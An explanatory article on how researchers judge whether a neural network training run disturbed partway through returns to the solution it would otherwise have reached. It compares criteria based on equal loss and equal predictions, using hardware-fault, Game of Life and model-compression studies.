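# Criteria for whether a perturbed training run returned to the same solution

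## Perturbed training runs and the target set they might return to

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. In a perturbed training run, an experimenter disturbs training partway through, for instance by adding noise to the numbers, deleting some of them or changing the order of the training examples, and then lets training continue. Researchers have no single test for whether the run returns to the solution it would have reached without the disturbance. They compare the disturbed network with an undisturbed one by their error, their answers, their internal activity, the way they arrive at their answers, or the error of networks whose numbers lie between theirs, and these comparisons can disagree.

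### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. An input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives the output, such as one score for each of ten kinds of object. A loss function measures the gap between the output and the correct answer as a single number, and the network's loss is the average of that number over the data.

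Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At every step the computer works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The exact slope depends on every training example, so the computer normally saves time by estimating it from a small random batch. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

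Two runs of the same recipe seldom end with the same weights, because training has several sources of randomness. Summers and Dinneen (2021) list the main ones in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The initial weights are random, the examples are shuffled, many recipes alter the examples at random (flipping an image left to right, for instance), and some randomly switch off parts of the network during training. Hardware is a less obvious source, because the software libraries that run networks on graphics processors (GPUs) often give up exact repeatability for speed. In one test, Summers and Dinneen measured an output difference of 0.003% from this cause alone. Such small differences are enough to produce different trained models, as *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports for GPU runs that shared both their initial weights and their sequence of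 batches.

Training runs can be repeated exactly if their randomness is controlled. Summers and Dinneen could make their GPU library deterministic, with a slowdown of roughly 15%. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), models trained for 10,000 steps on CPUs, with all other randomness fixed, ended with identical weights. Without such control, the unperturbed run would end somewhere different each time, so "where the run would have gone" has no definite meaning.

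### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

The idea that a process might return to its course after a push has a place in the theory of optimization too. In an essay of 2020, *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defined an optimizing system by three features. There is a target set, meaning a set of end states towards which the system tends to evolve. There is a larger set of starting states from which the system gets there, the basin of attraction. And the tendency survives perturbation: push the system while it is under way, and it still heads for the same target set. (Machine-learning papers also use "basin" for a region of weight settings with low loss. That is a different notion, since it concerns the height of the loss and says nothing about where training leads.)

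The target set must be smaller than the basin because, if any end state counted as a target, every system would reach its target after every push and the definition would apply to all of them. Flint also treats robustness as a matter of degree, which depends on how many aspects of the system one can disturb and how large a disturbance each can absorb.

Three of his examples show how differently a perturbed system can behave.

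His simplest case is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from an estimate x = 1 and applies gradient descent to the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero at √2. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, later steps push the estimate back towards √2. The perturbation changes the path and perhaps the number of steps, but given time to converge fully, the program ends with the same number as before.

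A growing tree that loses a branch still grows to full size, but with a different arrangement of branches. Flint's target set for this example contains every fully grown configuration of the tree, so the perturbation changes which member of the set the tree reaches.

Moving one ball a few inches while the balls on a billiard table are in motion makes them come to rest in a different layout. They have no tendency to correct for the change, so Flint concludes that the table is not an optimizing system.

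The verdict on the billiard table depends on how one defines the target set. Friction eventually stops the balls however they are disturbed, so the system would return to a target set made up of all layouts in which every ball is at rest. That set would also be smaller than the set of moving states that lead to it. The distinction between the tree and the billiard table arguably rests on a judgement that the interesting fact about a tree is its full size and the interesting fact about a billiard table is where the balls lie.

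The basin of attraction in Flint's square-root example is smaller than he claims. He takes it to include every number the computer can store, but the objective in his code has a second minimum at −√2, so an estimate overwritten with −1 settles there. With his step size of 0.001, an estimate overwritten with 20 jumps to −11.84 at the next step and also ends at −√2. An estimate overwritten with 30 jumps to −77.76, after which the steps grow without limit. A one-variable program can therefore return exactly, settle at a different minimum or diverge, depending on the size and direction of the perturbation.

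Flint uses gradient descent as an example but assumes a globally convex objective, which is bowl-shaped and has no separate valleys where descent could get stuck. The target set is then easy to define as the states in which the computer's memory holds the location of the global minimum. Training a linear model, which has a single layer, comes close to meeting this assumption. When Summers and Dinneen changed one initial weight of such a model by a single bit, the smallest change the computer can represent, the whole course of training stayed close to the original. The loss of a network with hidden layers (layers between input and output) is not convex. When Summers and Dinneen made the same kind of change to a 14-layer image classifier, its accuracy after three epochs was 41.27%, against 30.85% for the unchanged run. Flint's example does not define the target set for this kind of network,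 so it does not settle which of his three cases a perturbed training run resembles.

### Copy, perturb, compare

The basic experiment makes the comparison with "where it would have gone" concrete. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, set it out in a form that removes all other sources of difference:

1. Choose the initial weights of a network.
2. Train the network up to some step t.
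3. Make two copies. Leave one alone and add a small amount of noise to the weights of the other.
4. Train both copies on to a final step T, with identical batches in identical order, identical random alterations of the examples and repeatable computation.
5. Compare the two networks at step T.

The untouched copy is the reference run, and the altered copy is the perturbed run. The comparison is between their end points. The perturbed run is not expected to return to the weights it had at step t, because the reference run's weights have also changed since then.

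Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights with two kinds of noise. One imitates an extra training step on a randomly chosen batch, pushing the weights in a direction training might have taken anyway. The other is Gaussian noise, which spreads over all directions. They scaled both to the size of the network's initial weights, so a magnitude of 0.01 means a push of about 1% of that size. The timing of the perturbation can also vary. Their standard run trains for 25,000 steps on a set of small photographs, so a perturbation 0.5% of the way through falls at step 125.

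As a control, the experimenter can skip the noise in step 3. The two copies should then end with exactly the same weights, and Kwok and colleagues confirmed that theirs did. Any difference at step T therefore comes from the perturbation and its effect on later training. Kwok and colleagues adapted the design from earlier experiments by Jonathan Frankle and others, in which the two copies received different batches and different random alterations from step t onwards. That version is closer to ordinary training, but it keeps disturbing the runs until the end, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single perturbation. Experimenters can also replace the noise with another perturbation, such as removing weights, and keep the rest of the procedure.

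The question matters partly because engineers sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, which works only if training has brought the networks to suitably related solutions. Kwok and colleagues studied when this condition holds and found that changing a single weight early enough in training could break it.

### Why equal weights are too strict a test

Very different weights can define the same function in a neural network, so checking whether the two sets of weights are the same is the wrong test for step 5. Flint's square root, by contrast, would pass an equality test, up to rounding.

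Take a network with one input x and two hidden ReLU neurons:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x)

Let the incoming weights w₁ and w₂ be 1 and −1, and the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ be 2 and 3. Swapping the neurons makes the incoming weights −1 and 1 and the outgoing weights 3 and 2. All four weights change, but the output is the same for every x because the sum has the same two terms in a different order. The straight-line distance between the two sets of weights is √10, or about 3.2, and each set has a length of about 3.9.

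ReLU networks allow another change of this sort. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(10x) = 10·ReLU(x) for every x. For example, 0.2·ReLU(10x) equals 2·ReLU(x). The factor can be any positive number, so two networks that compute the same function can be arbitrarily far apart in weight space.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call such a change a symmetry, meaning a transformation of the weights that leaves the output unchanged on every possible input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orderings for a ReLU layer with d neurons, along with one free positive scale for each neuron. Ten neurons already have 3,628,800 orderings. Zhao and colleagues also describe a family of matrix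 transformations of the weights that cancel in the same way in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

Two networks can also be close in weight space but compute very different functions. If the first neuron above is rescaled by 1,000, its incoming weight becomes 1,000 and its outgoing weight becomes 0.002. Adding just 0.01 to the outgoing weight then raises the slope of the function for positive x from 2 to 12.

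A perturbed run might never end as a reordered or rescaled copy of the reference run, since the two start from nearly the same weights. But the equality test certainly fails in a simpler case, which follows from an invariance that *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes. Suppose that one corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel are then always multiplied by zero during training, so they affect neither the output nor the loss, and their gradient is zero. Because this recipe has no weight decay, training never changes them. If we add noise to only those weights at step t, the noise will still be there at step T, and every other weight will have followed exactly the same path as in the reference run. By the test of equal weights, the run never recovered, although the two networks agree on every image in which that corner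 is black. They may well differ on an image with a bright corner.

### The general form of a recovery criterion

A usable test has to specify what should be the same and how nearly the same it should be. A recovery criterion does this with a measured quantity, a distance on that quantity and a tolerance. Write θ for the final weights of the reference run, θ′ for those of the perturbed run, m for the measurement, d for the distance and τ for the tolerance. The perturbed run has returned if

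d(m(θ), m(θ′)) ≤ τ

Equality of weights is the special case in which m is the list of weights and τ is zero. Some measurements take both networks as input and give the distance between them directly. Either way, choosing a criterion supplies the target set missing from Flint's example, namely all the end states within the tolerance of the reference run's end state.

The tolerance matters as much as the quantity. Even the square-root program needs one, since Flint's code stops as soon as the slope falls below 10⁻⁸, which happens within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of √2. Runs that approach √2 from opposite sides stop on opposite sides of it, so their answers differ by about a billionth. For neural networks, two distances help set the tolerance. The unperturbed control gives a distance of zero, and an independent seed (a run of the same recipe from a different random initialization) shows how far apart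 two solutions normally lie. If the tolerance is wide enough for an independent seed to pass, the perturbed run can pass without having kept anything particular to the reference run.

Five kinds of criterion are in use or under discussion:

- Equal loss compares the average loss of the two networks on the same data.
- Equal predictions uses the disagreement rate, the share of test inputs on which the two networks give different answers.
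- Similar internal representations typically relies on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their internal activations.
- Linear connectivity uses the barrier, the largest rise in loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights, above the level interpolated from the two ends; two networks are linearly connected if their barrier is about zero.
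- Shared mechanisms compares the way the two networks compute their answers, described by the input features they depend on or by the algorithm they carry out.

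## Recovery as reaching the same loss

By the simplest criterion, a perturbed run has returned once its loss is as low as it would have been without the perturbation. The argument for this criterion is that, in gradient descent, the weights receive information about the task only through the slope of the loss. (Many recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this does not depend on the task.) Training therefore corrects a disturbance only if the disturbance changed the loss or its slope. Noise on weights attached to an always-black pixel changes neither, so gradient descent leaves it in place. So it seems unreasonable to expect gradient descent to restore anything except low loss.

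Loss is also easy to measure. Training already computes it at every step, and it is a single number whether the network has 25 weights or eight billion.

The last advantage of using loss is that an experimenter can fix the target set in advance as all networks whose loss is below some value c, much as a low objective defines success for Flint's square-root program. A criterion that compares two networks has no target set until someone has trained the reference run.

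### What "the same loss" leaves open

There are two versions of the criterion. Write L(θ) for the loss of the reference run and L(θ′) for that of the perturbed run:

- threshold: L(θ′) ≤ c
- gap: L(θ′) − L(θ) ≤ τ

Only the threshold version works without a reference run, but it needs a justified threshold c. When a perfect solution is known to exist, c can be close to zero. Nobody knows the lowest loss a given language model could reach, so an experimenter has to set c from earlier runs, which removes most of the advantage of not needing a reference run. In the gap version, a perturbed run also passes if it ends with a lower loss than the reference run. This is fine if the goal is a good network, but testing for the same result requires the absolute difference between the two losses.

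The choice of data used to measure the loss also matters. The argument from gradient descent supports using training loss, because descent lowers it. But users of the network care about its loss on new examples, and a run could regain its training loss without regaining its loss on new examples.

The remaining choices are when to measure and how large a gap to allow. Suppose the reference run's loss at step t is 3 + 1000/t. A perturbation at step 1,000 raises the perturbed run's loss from 4 to 6. The run takes 250 steps to return to 4, then follows the reference curve exactly 250 steps late.

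| Step | Reference run | Perturbed run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.000 | 6.000 | 2.000 |
| 1,250 | 3.800 | 4.000 | 0.200 |
| 2,000 | 3.500 | 3.571 | 0.071 |
| 4,000 | 3.250 | 3.267 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 3.100 | 3.103 | 0.003 |

The run returns to its own pre-perturbation loss in 250 steps. Its loss comes within 0.01 of the reference loss at about step 5,130 and within 0.001 at about step 15,940. However, the run never makes up any of its delay. The gap in loss closes only because the reference curve flattens, so almost any lasting delay will pass a gap test if training goes on long enough.

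Expressing the gap as a delay avoids this problem. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) did this for hardware faults in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without any error signal. They imitated it by flipping bits in the matrix multiplications of a GPU that was training language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. The faults occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. They chose this rate as a stress test, and it is far above what data centres report. After 10,000 steps the smallest model had a loss of 3.61, against 3.50 without faults. Across the model sizes, the fault-free runs had reached the faulty runs' final loss about 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, a delay of about 30 to 40 steps per fault.

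### Setting the tolerance

One natural tolerance is the spread in loss between undisturbed runs with different random initializations. Altenbernd and colleagues trained their smallest model from ten initializations and found a loss of 4.30 ± 0.006 after 1,000 steps. They then injected a fault at step 500 and varied its length. The average final loss was 4.30 for a one-step fault, 4.31 for three steps, 4.32 for five, 4.33 for seven and 4.35 for nine. By this measure, the runs had recovered from the shortest fault by the end of training but not from the longest.

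In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter threshold, the largest difference in final loss between any two of several repetitions of the same fault-free run. For a language model with 135 million weights, this was 0.000456. The spread between independent seeds is about thirteen times as large, though the two are not directly comparable because the models and training lengths differ. A perturbed run with a loss gap of 0.003 would be within the spread between independent seeds but outside the spread between exact repetitions.

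Xia and colleagues also measured the largest gap during training separately from the gap at the last step, and the two measures ranked faults differently. In a transformer's attention layers, "queries" and "keys" determine which earlier words the network draws on, and "values" carry the content it takes from them. Corrupted values produced large spikes in the loss that later training mostly removed. Corrupted queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest gaps at the end. An engineer who watches only for spikes could therefore miss the faults with the largest final effect. The likely reason is that softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, damps the immediate error, while the misdirected attention still alters later weight updates.

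If recovery is judged at the last step, the result also depends on how much training remains after the disturbance. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) a language model with seven billion weights, using machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of real faults. On some machines, the loss spiked midway through training and then settled, and the finished models performed well. On one machine, the loss spiked near the end, and the finished model answered no test question correctly. More training might have repaired it, but the planned training steps were finished.

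### Small networks that fail to recover

The clearest failures to regain a low loss come from networks that learn Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell is alive or dead. At each step, a cell with three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a live cell with two live neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set the 25 weights of a small ReLU network by hand so that it predicts the next grid perfectly. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let C be 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. The core of the network is then:

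h₁ = ReLU(N + 0.1C − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(N + C − 2)

output = ReLU(h₂ − 10h₁)

A dead cell with three live neighbours gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 1 and the cell comes alive. With four live neighbours, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2, and the output is 0. If the weight −10 becomes +10, the output for four neighbours becomes 12, and the network wrongly brings overcrowded cells to life.

A loss threshold near zero makes sense here because a perfect solution exists. Springer and Kenyon took a loss below 0.01 to mean that a network had reached stable, perfect accuracy. Only about 4.7% of random initializations of this minimal network succeeded. They took one success, perturbed it in various ways and retrained 128 copies for each kind of perturbation, for longer than such networks normally need.

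Flipping the sign of one randomly chosen weight in the trained solution made about 90% of the copies fail. Flipping one sign in the initial weights that had led to this solution made only about 20% fail. With random noise of up to 0.25 on each initial weight, about 36% failed.

Springer and Kenyon describe the sign flips as small changes, which is doubtful for the trained solution because a flip moves a weight by twice its size. They also say that small noise on the trained weights had little effect because those weights were large by comparison. If so, the flips must have been much larger than the noise. The 90% figure shows that these networks often cannot recover from a substantial change to one weight, but not that they are fragile under every small disturbance.

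Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, repeated the perturbations with other activation functions, the functions that neurons apply to their summed inputs. None of their 16 minimal ReLU networks learned the game, so they perturbed ReLU networks with twice as many filters (groups of weights that scan the grid). They perturbed both trained and initial weights, either by flipping up to eight signs or by adding noise of magnitude up to 1. Every kind of network retrained less reliably after some perturbations. ReLU networks failed more often as the number of flips grew. In networks with trainable quadratic activations, only noise of 0.75 or more did notable harm, although sign flips in the trained weights did some.

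Networks with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, had learned the game in 94% of ordinary runs, but their retraining deteriorated most under sign flips. So a training recipe that reliably reaches low loss from random weights can still often fail to do so from a damaged solution. The comparison with ReLU is uneven because the SiLU networks were only half as wide.

Ahmed and Davis counted a run as successful if it classified every cell of 304 validation grids correctly. This criterion can give a different result from a loss threshold. A run with one wrong cell among the 311,296 would fail, though the error would hardly affect the average loss. A network that gave every correct answer a probability of only 0.6 would pass with a loss of 0.51, far above Springer and Kenyon's threshold.

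### Recovery controllers

Engineers can also add a mechanism that forces the loss back down. Barak Or tested one in a January 2026 preprint, *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*. He trained an 18-layer image classifier (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 250 steps with 20 random seeds, and multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps starting at step 120. After each proposed update, his controller computes the loss on 16 fixed examples and compares it with a running average from earlier accepted steps. If the loss exceeds that average by more than a set tolerance, the controller discards the update and restores the last accepted weights and the optimizer's internal memory.

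Without the controller, the loss on the 16 examples jumped and then fell slowly, at very different speeds for different seeds. With it, the loss peaked lower and came back down sooner. In the uncontrolled runs, the overall size of the weights rose after the perturbation and stayed high until the end. The weights therefore did not return to their earlier values as the loss fell, though the larger weights may still compute the same function.

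Because the controller reloads a saved state, its success is little evidence of whether training corrects disturbances on its own. In addition, Or proves that no accepted update can raise the measured loss more than the tolerance above the running average. This limits the damage at each step but does not guarantee a return to the reference run's loss, and his bound on the worst loss grows by one tolerance with every step.

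### Equal loss and drifting weights

The hardware studies provide the strongest evidence that loss can look undisturbed while the network changes. Ma and colleagues paired each of 15 faulty machines with a healthy one and trained the same eight-billion-weight language model on both, using identical data. Their software made healthy machines agree exactly, so any difference came from the faults. Over 2,500 steps, the loss curves were nearly identical on every machine, but the weights on the faulty machines moved steadily away from those on the healthy ones. One machine made no detectable error until about step 450, after which its weights drifted quickly too. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the faults start the divergence and the shape of the loss surface drives it.

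They also conclude that the faults push the models towards different local minima, but their evidence for this is weaker. Training was planned for 100,000 steps, and the runs ended at 2,500, shortly after the initial phase in which the step size grows. Neither model was near a minimum by then, and the distance between weights alone cannot show that two networks lie in different loss basins.

Altenbernd and colleagues also found, in their smaller models, that faults could shift the weights without much effect on the loss. Faults shifted the weights at every location in the computation where they were injected, but most left the loss close to normal, and a larger shift did not always mean a higher loss. Networks with nearly equal losses can also make different predictions. Xia and colleagues built a protection scheme that recomputes vulnerable operations, and in a test on a model with a billion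 weights it brought the final loss to within 0.00004 of the fault-free run. The most likely next token (a word or part of a word) still differed between the two networks at 0.9% of positions.

These results support the main objection to the criterion, that two networks with equal loss can differ in everything else, including their answers, their internal activity and how they solve the task. Equal loss is only one condition on millions of weights. Runs from independent seeds usually reach equal loss too. For example, the spread across ten initializations was only ±0.006.

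Defenders of this criterion can reply that a system may have many acceptable end states. A tree that regrows with different branches has still recovered, and a company that only needs a language model with a certain loss has no reason to prefer one set of weights to another that reaches it. Accepting so many end states may make the claim of recovery too weak to be informative. Even setting that aside, the reply is convincing only if low loss is all that anyone wants from the network. An engineer who has tested the reference run's behaviour may also want those results to hold for the perturbed run, and matching loss does not ensure this because two networks with the same average loss can make errors on different inputs.

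## Recovery as making the same predictions

Under this criterion, a perturbed run has returned to the same solution once its network makes the same prediction as the reference run's network on every input. The argument for it is that users see only a network's predictions. If two networks give every photograph the same label, a company can replace one with the other without customers noticing.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about compressed language models. It distinguishes capability metrics, such as accuracy, which score each network separately, from distance metrics, which compare two networks directly. Because a compressed model has to stand in for the original, the paper recommends reporting its distance from the original as well as its accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a perturbed run that is supposed to match a reference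 run.

Comparing predictions also avoids the problem that symmetries cause when comparing weights. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that outputs have a fixed meaning. The third score, for example, stands for the same class in both networks, so there is no need to match the parts of one network to the parts of the other.

### The disagreement rate and its bounds

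The simplest measure is the disagreement rate D, the share of test inputs with different answers, which much of the literature calls churn. It does not require correct labels, but the accuracy of the two networks limits the values it can take. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, and suppose that each input has one correct answer. Two networks that are both right give the same answer, so they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The share of such inputs is at most e₁ + e₂. For the lower limit, let the first network be the less accurate one. The second network is wrong on at most a share e₂ of the inputs, so on at least e₁ − e₂ of them the first is wrong and the second is right. Together:

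|e₁ − e₂| ≤ D ≤ min(e₁ + e₂, 1)

Two runs that are 98% accurate on the same 10,000 images make 200 errors each. If they give the same wrong labels to the same 200 images, they never disagree. If they fail on the same images but always choose different wrong labels, they disagree on 2% of images. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 400 images, or 4%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) calculates that networks with 90% and 91% accuracy can disagree on between 1% and 19% of inputs.

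The bounds are much looser on hard tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates this with a language model fine-tuned from two seeds, where both versions are 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions. This is the largest disagreement possible at that accuracy, so it shows the worst case rather than the typical one.

### Correcting for accuracy and for chance

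A disagreement rate of 3% is close to the maximum for two networks with 98% accuracy and very low for two with 60%. Klabunde and colleagues describe two corrections. One divides D by the error rate of one of the networks. The other rescales D so that 0 is the lowest value the two error rates allow and 1 is the highest:

(D − |e₁ − e₂|) / (min(e₁ + e₂, 1) − |e₁ − e₂|)

If the two runs with 98% accuracy disagree on 1% of images, the first correction gives 0.5 and the second 0.25.

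Networks can also agree by chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = 1 − D / (1 − p)

Here p is the agreement we would expect if each network gave each answer as often as it does now, but the two networks' answers were unrelated. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two networks inspect machine parts, each flags 2% of them as defective, and they never flag the same part. They agree on 96% of parts. Chance would give 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, so κ is about −0.02. A 5% tolerance on the raw disagreement rate would still accept this pair.

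### Comparing probabilities

Most networks output a probability for each possible answer, and the disagreement rate uses only the largest. The total variation distance uses all of them. For two sets of probabilities P and Q it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

summed over all answers v. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set into the other. Suppose that one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, with "dog" taking the rest. They give the same answer at a distance of 0.48. If the probabilities for "cat" are 0.51 and 0.49, the answers differ at a distance of only 0.02.

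A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P(v)·log(P(v)/Q(v)). It has no upper limit, because Q can be almost zero where P is not. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by taking the mean of the KL divergences of P and of Q from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it lies between 0 and 1.

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove that merging outputs, for instance by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes", can never increase the total variation distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For total variation, this is because differences with opposite signs may cancel when added but cannot grow. The theorem does not cover choosing the most probable answer, which can turn a tiny distance into disagreement, as in the example with 0.51 and 0.49. So a small distance between probabilities does not guarantee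 equal answers, or vice versa.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

The one-bit experiments of Summers and Dinneen are the clearest evidence that a perturbed run can match the original's accuracy while making different predictions. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points across runs with different one-bit changes. The table compares the disagreement between these runs' predictions with that between runs in which every source of randomness varied.

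| Data set | Accuracy | Disagreement, all randomness varied | Disagreement, one-bit change | First disagreement rate ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.0% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 1.07 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 71.9% | 20.7% | 20.6% | 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, runs with one-bit changes made predictions no more alike than those of independent seeds. Any tolerance strict enough to reject an independent seed would reject these runs too. The runs stayed clearly closer only on MNIST. Each one-bit run had a different weight changed, and the figures compare these runs with each other, not with an unperturbed run. A small language model behaved like the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Its most likely next word differed in 17.7% of cases after one-bit changes and in 17.4%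 when all randomness varied. In a linear model, the one-bit changes did not alter any test predictions.

The correction for accuracy changes the ranking. ImageNet has the highest raw disagreement, but relative to the number of errors CIFAR-10 has more.

The CIFAR-10 runs still share many of their errors. If two networks with 90% accuracy made errors independently, they would disagree on at least 18% of the images. These runs disagree on only 10.7%, so both networks must be wrong on the same images at least 4.65% of the time, which is nearly half of each network's errors.

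### Is the variation harmless?

Keller Jordan argued that differences between runs matter less than they seem to. The first version of his paper, *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), called this variance "harmless and inevitable" in its title. A later version, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), dropped the phrase but kept the main results.

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. He split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second, so their advantage was almost entirely luck with particular images. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points.

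The "inevitable" part rests on a property called class-wise calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label "cat" are cats. In a task with two classes, if a share q of runs label an image "cat", two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q). If the image is a cat with probability q, as calibration implies, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is the same number. The average disagreement rate therefore equals the average error rate, and the same calculation works with more classes. Two calibrated runs with 98% accuracy should disagree on about 2% of inputs, the middle of the possible range. The CIFAR-10 figures of Summers and Dinneen fit this well (10.7% disagreement and 10% error), but their ImageNet figures do not (20.7% and 28.1%).

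These results support calling the differences between runs "harmless" only for someone who cares about average accuracy. One photograph in Jordan's test set received the correct label in 36.2% of runs, so a person who relies on that label would get a right or wrong answer depending on the run. According to *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, a model is undesirable if many of its answers change whenever engineers retrain it, even if every version is accurate. This is compatible with Jordan's finding, which strengthens the case against judging recovery by accuracy because it means that accuracy barely distinguishes one run from another.

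Disagreement can also be useful in practice. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tries to predict which of a chemistry network's answers would change if a scientist retrained it on a fresh sample of data. Training a second network and checking where the two disagreed identified the unstable answers better than the first network's own uncertainty did on all eight data sets in the comparison.

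Jordan found exceptions to his rule. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, an early language model, a thousand times, some runs were better than others. He estimated the spread in their true accuracy at 2.08 percentage points, about ten times that of the smaller version.

### Compressed models

Compression makes a finished network smaller or faster. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights. Compressing a network without retraining it is a perturbation at the last step of the run, so it shows how much the perturbation changes the network's predictions but not whether training would restore them.

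Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama 2 and Yi language models in several ways and counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Flips leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those on the multiple-choice tasks would have raised the figures by 20% to 40%.

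Gains and losses can balance even though a model usually has more right answers to lose, and a wrong answer can change to another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two most probable options, which is smaller when the model is wrong, so a disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. In the largest Llama 2 model, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones on a broad knowledge test. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and compression changes 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. The model loses 30 right answers, and if half of the 60 changed wrong answers become right, it gains 30. Its accuracy is still 60%, but 6% of its answers have flipped between right and wrong, and 9% have changed in total.

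A language model's average loss can hide changes in the same way. If compression makes some tokens more probable and others less, the effects on the average log-probability can cancel. Dutta and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the quantized models, whose log-probabilities looked like the original model's with symmetric noise added.

In 2026, Qamar and colleagues compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary as well as counting changed answers. For one 4-bit model on a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.84% of answers flipped, but the total variation distance was 0.56. That distance is less alarming than it looks because it describes the probabilities of the next token after the question, whereas the answers came from scoring complete options. Some of the shifted probability may have moved between tokens that don't affect the choice.

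*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates flips into gains and losses. If f is the share of flips that are gains, then

new score = old score + number of flips × (2f − 1) / number of questions

If 60 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, the score stays the same when half the flips are gains and rises by 2.4 percentage points when 70% are. A perturbed run can therefore fail the prediction test because it became better than its reference run. However, when Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade free-form conversations, the models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals.

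There is also a formula for how far a small disturbance moves the outputs before any retraining. *TPV* (2025) takes its name from test prediction variance, the average squared change in a network's outputs when random noise disturbs its weights. For small independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, it is approximately

σ² × average over inputs of the summed squared slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights

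Two networks that make identical predictions can differ greatly in how much the same weight noise changes their outputs, so a perfect score on the prediction test does not mean that they would respond alike to the next perturbation. For example, the one-neuron networks 2·ReLU(1·x) and 0.2·ReLU(10·x) compute the same function. At x = 1, the first network's slopes with respect to its outgoing and incoming weights are 1 and 2, so independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each weight gives an output variance of 0.01 × (1 + 4) = 0.05. The second network's slopes are 10 and 0.2, and the same noise gives a variance of about 1.0.

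When the compressed networks come from separate training runs, some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between seeds. To account for this, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) flags an image only if the most common label among many pruned networks differs from the most common label among many unpruned ones. The same design would suit perturbed runs, but would require training many of them.

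### The choice of inputs

The main objection to this criterion is that it measures agreement only on the inputs someone chose. If two networks agree on 10,000 randomly drawn test images, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of images from the same source, but this bound doesn't apply to images from elsewhere. For example, the network with noise on its corner-pixel weights would show perfect agreement as long as that corner is black in every test image.

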